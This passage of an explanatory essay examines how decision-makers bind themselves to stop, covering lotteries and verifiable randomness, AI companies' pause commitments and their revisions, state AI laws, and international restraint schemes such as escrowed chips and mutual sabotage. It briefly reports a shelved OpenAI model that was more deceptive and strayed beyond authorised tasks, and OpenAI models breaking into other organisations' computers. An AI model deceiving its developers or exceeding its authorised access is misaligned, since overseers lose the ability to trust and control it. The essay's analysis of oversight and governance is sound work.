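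The bottom row describes a choice between two safety plans when exactly one would work and nobody knows which. If everyone follows the same plan, either all of humanity's branches survive or none do. If a quantum measurement chooses the plan, half the branches are certain to survive. Using the measurement is worthwhile only if a guaranteed half is better than an even chance that all survive. Someone who values each branch in proportion to its weight has no reason to prefer either option.

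Sempere later added that he was "No longer as excited", and quoted two comments that had changed his mind. The first was that there are so many branches that a deliberate split is astronomically unlikely to make the difference between some surviving and none. The second was that quantum-level noise already affects how parents' DNA recombines, so different people are born in different branches, and the branches' histories should diverge substantially within a few centuries at most. The second objection is weaker if the catastrophe is only decades away. The first is harder to answer, but splitting could still ensure that a sizeable share of the branches survives, as in the example of the two plans.

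The proposal is also useless if the many-worlds interpretation is false. Even if it is true, randomising means sometimes choosing the worse option. Suppose one plan gives a 60% chance of survival and the other 40%, independently. An even quantum draw between them raises the chance that at least one branch survives from 60% to 76%, but lowers the average chance of survival from 60% to 50%. Without a special concern for having at least one surviving branch, this is worse than choosing the better plan. If the plans are equally good, randomising doesn't lower the average chance of survival, but an ordinary coin is just as good for anyone without that special concern.

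### Who would obey an unwelcome draw?

It is much easier to agree to a lottery than to obey it. Drawing a card to decide whether to close the collider would have cost CERN 17,000 francs on average, but drawing the card that closed it would have cost the whole 3.3 billion. Stewart (2007), in *An iterated search for influence from the future*, doubted that physicists had the "community self-discipline" to close the collider for good. He expected them to say "we didn't really mean it" and go ahead.

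A laboratory could also accept the principle of a lottery but dispute the result. Suppose it agrees to stop a project if a coin lands tails, but always finds fault with the first tails and tosses again. The chance of stopping falls from 50% to 25%, and to 12.5% if it allows itself a second retoss. This could happen even if each objection sounds reasonable, because few people look for faults in a draw that went their way.

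Drawing the collider card would have given anyone who took the theory seriously some reason to think the collider more dangerous. But tossing a coin to choose between two safety plans gives no evidence about which is safer. If the head of a laboratory thought one plan gave a 60% chance of survival and the other 40%, she would still think so after the toss, and following the result could lower the chance of survival by 20 percentage points on her own estimate. She would need a strong reason to agree to the toss, such as a deal with people who held the opposite view.

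Stewart's remedy was to draw a new card every day, week or month to decide only whether the collider would run during that period. People would accept a week's pause more readily than permanent closure, so the odds of a pause could be set higher. But he found that the backward causation would not show up in a statistical analysis of the runs. Short pauses would also reduce risk only slightly. If each week of operation carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the risk over a year would be about 5.1%, and pausing one week in ten would lower it to about 4.6%.

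People do obey some lotteries. Sempere mentions that ESPR, a summer programme for teenagers, used quantum randomness to decide whether to admit some of its students, possibly in 2019. The organisers lose little by choosing one similar applicant over another, so they have hardly any reason to cheat. This example is therefore weak evidence about what a laboratory would do if a draw required it to abandon years of work.

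### The draft lottery of 1969

Governments have enforced lotteries with much higher stakes. On 1 December 1969, the United States drew birth dates to decide the order in which it would call young men to fight in Vietnam, numbering the dates from 1 to 366 as they were drawn. According to EBSCO's *Draft lottery (1969)*, the military called men with numbers up to 195 during 1970. The officials had a much easier task than a laboratory bound by its own draw, because the law compelled other people to accept the result.

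The 1970 draft lottery was not properly random. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, reprints a newspaper account of the preparations. Officials put the dates into capsules month by month, pushing each new month into a box with the earlier ones, so January's capsules were mixed eleven times and December's only once. An officer shook the box, but nobody stirred the capsules after they were poured into a bowl, and people drew mostly from the top.

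In a fair draw, each month's average number should have been close to 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) gives averages of 201.2 for January and 121.5 for December. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) shows that 109 of the 183 lowest numbers went to dates in the second half of the year and 74 to dates in the first half. A fair draw would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 draws.

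The same kind of mistake had spoiled the draft lottery of 1940. Officials emptied numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred, and no number between 300 and 600 appeared in the first 2,400 draws. The director of the draft acknowledged the problem in a report to the president, but officials repeated the mistake in 1969.

The White House knew about the fault within two weeks, and statisticians and politicians called for a new draw. A student asked a court to stop the call-ups, but the judge refused, according to Stilwell's *How the Vietnam draft wasn't as random as you think*. The result stood, which was unfair to men born late in the year, but a new draw would have taken good numbers away from men who already had them. A lottery therefore needs a rule, agreed before anyone knows the result, about which faults would justify drawing again.

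People could detect the bias in the 1969 draft lottery because it produced 366 results. A draw to decide about a laboratory would produce only one, and nobody could tell from a single "stop" whether it had been fair. The statistician John Tukey, who advised on repairing the draft lottery, argued that randomness lies in the process and cannot be judged from one outcome. Even a small handling error could matter when a card is very unlikely. If poor shuffling made CERN's closing card ten times as likely, the chance that drawing it meant something would fall from one in six to about one in 50.

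### Making a draw checkable

Tukey recommended combining several sources of chance. If two people each toss a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match, a cheat with a two-headed coin gains nothing as long as the other coin is fair. For the draft lottery of July 1970, officials loaded dates into one drum and numbers into another, each in an order taken from random tables. They turned the drums for an hour before drawing from both. Starr finds no sign of bias in the results.

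Rivals can hold a lottery without meeting by combining numbers they each choose. Suppose three parties each choose a digit and agree that the laboratory will stop if the sum of the digits ends in 0. If at least one digit is truly random and the others do not depend on it, the chance of stopping is exactly one in ten. But if the first two parties announce 7 and 4 before the third chooses, the third can prevent the stop by choosing any digit except 9.

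Sealed values solve this problem. Each party adds a long random string to its digit and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short fingerprint but is practically impossible to reverse. All three publish their fingerprints first and reveal their digits and strings afterwards. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, so nobody can change a digit without being caught. Without the random string, a rival could compute the fingerprints of all ten digits and see which one matched.

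The last party to reveal can still influence the result. If the others have revealed 7 and 4 and its own sealed digit is 9, it knows the total will end in 0 and can refuse to open its value. If the group then starts again, one such refusal cuts the chance of stopping from 10% to 1%. Counting a refusal as a "stop" prevents this but lets any party that wants the project stopped force that result. A large deposit, forfeited by anyone who refuses, discourages both kinds of refusal, unless the decision is worth more to the party than the deposit.

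A public randomness beacon avoids this problem by publishing fresh random numbers at fixed times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that releases 512 random bits every minute, digitally signed so that users can check their source. A laboratory could announce in January that it will take the first value published after noon on 1 March, divide it by ten, and stop if the remainder is 0. Anyone could work out the result within a minute, and a second draw would be an obvious breach. The laboratory has to name the time and the rule in advance, or it could search past values for one it liked.

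Users of a single beacon have to trust its operator, who could see a value before publishing it or choose it. The drand network reduces this risk by having several organisations produce each number together, so no small group of them can predict or control it. Parties that trust none of the operators can add their own sealed digits to the beacon's value.

These methods can prove that the result of a draw was to stop, but they cannot make a laboratory obey. If software cut the power whenever the beacon's output meant stopping, the laboratory could not back out, even if an abrupt shutdown were dangerous.

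## Have AI companies kept their promises to stop?

Several AI companies have promised to halt their work under stated conditions. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to stop training or releasing models if one reaches a stated level of danger before stated safeguards are ready, and to wait until they are. The danger might be that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The safeguards might be filters that block such requests, and security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

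People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on such a promise. A company that expects no danger thinks it will never have to stop, while a worried company has reason to want the restraint. The promise also gives engineers a reason to build the safeguards early, so that the company doesn't have to stop.

Promises to stop suffer from time inconsistency, meaning that a company can make one sincerely and still find it too expensive to keep when the time comes. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that it will have to stop for six months and lose $5 billion. The promise costs it $0.5 billion on average, so if it brings $1 billion in goodwill and recruits, the company makes it sincerely. If the condition for stopping is later met, the company would lose $5 billion by stopping but perhaps only $2 billion in reputation by continuing, so it continues. It may lose even less if it sees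 the condition coming and rewrites the promise first.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs (Anthropic, 2026). More capable models required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards instead of ASL-2, and the company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

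As late as 2025, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not generally depend on what rivals did, but it had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. From October 2024, if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could also lower its own, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

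The version in force is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and its changelog covers the eight before it.

| Version | In force from | Main change affecting the promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Halt training or release if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Same promise, with an overall safety argument in place of prescribed tests, and full assessments every six months instead of three |
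| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next danger level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promises to delay now depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An independent trust can request outside reviews |
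| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic met the old promise the one time it had to tighten its safeguards. In May 2025 it could not show that its newest models were below the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, so it put the stricter safeguards in place. They were ready, so it never had to halt. But in the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to the risk. That may well be right, but it is awkward that the company narrowed the standard just when it had to meet it.

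### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to halt regardless of what its rivals did. The company now lists what it plans to do whatever others do and, separately, more demanding measures that the whole industry should take, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It moved its own safety goals to a published Roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

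Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement, since a RAND report had found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

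These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of AI development. A commenter under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this with rough numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

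The conclusion assumes that no other developer would follow. If a halt by all developers raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping first would be the better choice as long as it had more than a 57% chance of persuading the others. That is a high threshold, but a company that says publicly that it won't stop alone makes it less likely that others will follow. Any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument for continuing, and if they all act on it, none of them stops.

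GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's lead also draws those rivals into a faster race to build superintelligence, and that its safety standards are nowhere near high enough to justify that.

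Anthropic did not break the text of its 2023 promise, because it changed the promise before reaching the higher thresholds, published its reasons and followed its own procedure for amendments. But the promise was useful only if it still applied when halting became expensive, and the people it was meant to restrain could rewrite it. The chief executive and a senior safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose directors. The company does not have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect.

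### What the companies still promise

Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
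- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither covers a race with a careless competitor close behind, which is the race people worry about most and the one in which a company would lose the most by stopping. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It could also go ahead on the basis that its own models add little to a risk others are already creating. It would then have to explain this in a published Risk Report, which both the board and the Trust would have to approve.

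OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. OpenAI makes these judgements itself. If two companies both have such a clause, each can cite the other's relaxed standard as a reason to relax its own, so both can keep weakening their standards even though neither wanted to go first.

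OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a far more generous promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This would end a race by having OpenAI join the leader instead of asking the leader to slow down. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, how close the rival is and what help would involve. A company that has fallen behind will seldom find its rival trustworthy enough to join, and nobody outside the company could prove that it had judged dishonestly.

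### The condition arrives

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely. A doubled pace means two years of progress in one, so if computing power and algorithms together normally multiply effective scale by 9 a year, they would instead multiply it by 81.

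In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this definition. A steady or slowing pace of progress no longer counts, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told US securities regulators it had determined that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

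The condition arose about eight and a half months after Anthropic withdrew its general promise to halt. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards before training or deploying models that dangerous. Under version 3.4, it has to delay only if one of the two situations above applies. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company in the lead will struggle to show that no competitor will soon catch up.

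It is also unclear when the condition was first met. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's internal evidence in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a companion study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold set at double the normal pace falls in the middle of that range, so a company could honestly date the crossing months earlier or later, and would be tempted to choose the later date.

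Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI companies have kept their promises to stop. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors speed up. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. Readers have to take those conclusions on trust, but that is better than having only the company's word.

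### Scoring earlier pledges

Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and found four shortfalls (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some tests without clearly having the authority, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the required safety margin. It judged the danger minimal in every case. It then dealt with the late tests partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the old deadline had forced hurried work. The reason is respectable, but the change shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by changing the rule.

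Anthropic has also beaten some of its targets. One goal in its Roadmap was to find ways round its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to try. It reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Engineers can meet a goal like this by doing more work, whereas keeping a promise to stop requires them to stop work they want to do.

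Independent researchers have scored a wider set of pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with none.

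In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Unlike the 2023 commitments, these could require a company to stop. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so each decides how much the pledge requires.

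Twelve companies later published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure how thorough the written plans are, not whether the companies follow them. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, because it allows the company to go ahead while the absolute risk is high if its own contribution to that risk is small enough and the board and the Trust agree.

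### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

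Among publicly known cases, this is about the closest to an if-then commitment working as designed. OpenAI set a standard, a model failed it, and the company gave up a planned launch. The setback was limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The successor scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, so the pause seems to have prevented the release of a model worse than its predecessor without producing one that was clearly better.

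OpenAI also had little to gain at the time by releasing a model known to misbehave. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

OpenAI's managers could have reversed the decision, but perhaps not alone. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, a safety committee of its nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it, though nothing obliges the committee to do so. The committee is part of OpenAI, but it answers to the attorney general, who can ask what it did.

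### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

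Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. It also doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could find a serious problem in March, still be fixing it in September while training continues, and say it had kept its word. Any signatory could drop out without permission.

Signing also required little change from several of the companies, which already had some of these controls, and refusing to join the president's accord might have hurt them more than joining. The outside auditors may prove the most useful part, because they could give the public a source other than the company to trust. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

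### Anthropic's six weeks

In September, Amodei called for slower gains in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November he said that Anthropic had acted on this. He announced several separate measures, which many headlines described as a six-week delay to a release. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted this delay of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better, but gave no date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one model.

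In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long.

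He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, losing six weeks now is equivalent to losing about twelve at the old pace, or eight to eighteen across METR's range. This assumes that the pause really loses time. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and planned to spend the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders have no published earlier schedule to compare with the new one. A reply suggested that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

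The reassignment of staff is harder to explain as ordinary business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, off the teams that build its models. Anthropic could move them back, but many people would notice.

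Investors don't seem to have regarded any of this as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, adding more than $70 billion to the value of a company worth over a trillion. Investors may have been responding to something else that morning, or have thought that care now would prevent an expensive accident or harsh regulation later. The rise doesn't prove that the delay did Anthropic no harm, since it may still lose ground to its rivals. But a company that was bluffing would be just as willing to make an announcement that raised its share price, so the delay is weak evidence of commitment.

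Nobody outside Anthropic could have made it wait until January. Investors might bring claims against a listed company that lied about its delay, but a company that truthfully announced a change of mind would be in a much stronger position. Anthropic also paused under a chief executive who considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is a very broad if-then commitment, since it sets no threshold and leaves Anthropic alone to judge whether the condition holds.

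### How far the law reaches

Governments have begun to turn published safety policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

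New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), they will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, about 18 hours of revenue for a company at the threshold. An Illinois law, also effective at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state does.

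These laws can punish a company for ignoring its published rules, but the company still writes most of those rules. California could fine a company that promised in its framework to halt at a certain threshold and then carried on, but a company that first removed the promise and published its reasons would have complied. Anthropic removed such a promise and published its reasons in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. An auditor in Illinois would also be unable to check a company against a rule it had deleted.

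Companies can also choose which of their promises the law applies to. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would probably not violate the duty to follow the framework, although lying about it might violate the ban on false statements.

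The European Union goes further. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They choose the criteria but must show them to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, enough to rival the profits from an early launch. But a European sales ban would not stop a company from training and using a model in America.

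Amodei now wants American law to cover training as well. He suggests slowing development either by blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist or by limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and he prefers the first. A federal centre for AI standards could have the power to decide when a pause was warranted. Such a law would restore much of what Anthropic promised in 2023, but a company's board could no longer vote to cancel it.

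## Can rivals in AI bind themselves to one another?

An American law on AI training could slow every AI company in the United States, but it would not reassure a foreign government that fears how the United States might use AI. To address that fear, Patell and Guest consider a US pledge never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way in any dispute. Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible, but a rival that expects the United States to gain one might attack first, and the pledge would give that rival a reason to wait.

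The government would have to make the pledge, even though companies build the AI, because rivals may not distinguish between the two. After a Google DeepMind program surpassed human players at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Why a rival might not believe the promise

The gain from breaking a promise between rivals may grow much faster than any penalty for breaking it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that outweighs the gain today may deter nobody once AI has multiplied the gain. The penalty may also shrink, because other countries will have little leverage over a state that no longer needs them, and American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they have benefited from the breach.

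The promise also faces the type shift problem, since a more aggressive government may be in charge by the time the advantage arrives. The rival then has to compare a war now with the risk of domination later. In the model it waits only if

chance of a change ≤ loss from war now / loss from being dominated.

If those losses are 20 and 100, the rival tolerates a chance of up to 20%. With a 10% chance each year that an aggressive government takes over for good, the cumulative chance passes 20% in the third year. If the rival instead counts domination as a loss of 1,000, it tolerates only 2%, and the promise would stop working within three months.

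These figures assume that the rival is certain the United States will get the advantage. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure. If a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States gets it first and a 30% chance that it would then abuse it, the combined risk is 7.5%. A rival with a limit of 20% would not attack even without a promise. For a rival with a limit of 2%, a promise would have to reduce the chance of abuse from 30% to 8%. That is a large reduction, but it requires much less than complete trust. The promise might also need to last only until the rival catches up.

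### Taking the option away

A government can become so powerful that a penalty no longer deters it, so Patell and Guest also look for "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would leave the United States unable to dominate its rivals even if it wanted to. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that cannot do dangerous things, such as design new weapons, or that refuse to do them no matter who asks.

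Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. A rival would also need proof that the United States was not hiding other systems, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the country. A system that looked harmless could still do the science behind a new weapon. It could also help build a successor without the same limits, unless every system was made to refuse such work. But limits that nobody can remove are dangerous, because engineers might be unable to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

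Three more speculative devices would work on weapons and property.

An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Its owner would have a reason to fake an attack, and the enemy would have a reason to hide a real one. A simpler version would disable a missile that crossed into a particular country's airspace, since the missile would only have to detect its own location. Shields of either kind would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal.

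Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a set date, an aggressive government could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest permanently depositing AI chips in a foreign country and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after an attack. The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because a deposit worth 5% of national income today would be worth only 0.5% if AI multiplied the economy tenfold. The deposit might therefore have to grow with the economy or consist of things AI cannot make plentiful, such as historical treasures. The United States might also take its property back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

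Automatic degradation would remove the third party. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important American military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. A complaint from one participant started a countdown, and United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A kill switch is riskier than sanctions, because an enemy that could fake evidence of an American attack could disarm the United States. Officials with the power to cancel the shutdown could prevent this, but they could also cancel it after a real first strike.

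| Measure | What would restrain the United States | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into AI systems | Models cannot or will not help to attack a rival | Reliable refusal, and proof that no other systems exist |
| Limits built into chips | Hardware blocks forbidden uses | The chips, which may take several years to develop |
| Active shields | Weapons fire only after an attack | Sensors and software that neither side can fool |
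| Escrowed chips | A foreign host can destroy them | A host both sides accept, and a large enough deposit |
| Automatic degradation | Data centres lose power after a first strike | A detector nobody can fool and a switch nobody can bypass |

Of the three speculative devices, escrow needs the least new technology, but all three face the same political obstacle. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today. The United States could start with smaller steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or requiring earlier notice to Congress of covert attacks. Patell and Guest expect each step to be weak by itself, but hope that several together would reassure a rival that was already unsure whether it had anything to fear.

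### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that rival states distrust one another. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja write as if states could never earn one another's trust by showing restraint.

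*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to poisoning models, and then to destroying data centres and chip supply chains. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, includes strikes on the power plants that supply data centres. If the threat is convincing enough, states hold back their own projects and nobody has to carry it out.

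This threat has an advantage over nuclear retaliation in that carrying it out stops the dangerous project, whereas the defender in the territory game gained nothing by retaliating. A state may therefore have good reason to carry out the threat when the time comes, and needs no machine or sealed order to bind it.

But sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear war, so it has to be far more likely to deter a rival. In the territory game, a 1-in-11 chance of retaliation was enough. Suppose a state gains 50 by finishing its project and loses 20 if a rival destroys it. It will go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 71%. If the gain is 500, the chance has to be above 96%.

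Rivals therefore need to know when to strike. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that deterrence needs a stage of progress that rivals can observe and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear attack is a clear red line for nuclear deterrence and that MAIM has no equivalent. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is handling customers' queries or training a system that will automate AI research. A rival that waits for proof may be too late, but striking too early means attacking an ordinary business.

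*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM would work only if the important governments already believed in it. A government that has never accepted the rules may treat a cyberattack on its data centres as the start of a war. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous projects smaller and easier to hide, so the arrangement would probably be temporary. The paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

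Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anybody recommended it, so the useful task is making those threats more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the escalation ladder and make it common knowledge that they are ready to use it. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would make governments less likely to mistake limited sabotage for general war. The measures do much less about the missing red line, because a state can publish exactly what it will do to a forbidden project and still be unable to recognise one.

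### Pausing when others pause

Rivals could instead agree to stop together. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would honour a voluntary halt, since armed forces want some of the very abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Companies have somewhat different incentives. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme for them with five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
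2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers study what went wrong and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

The pause would also halt the publication of related research and access to similar models already on sale. Participants could not publish the weights of their best models, because nobody could cut off access once thousands of people had downloaded them.

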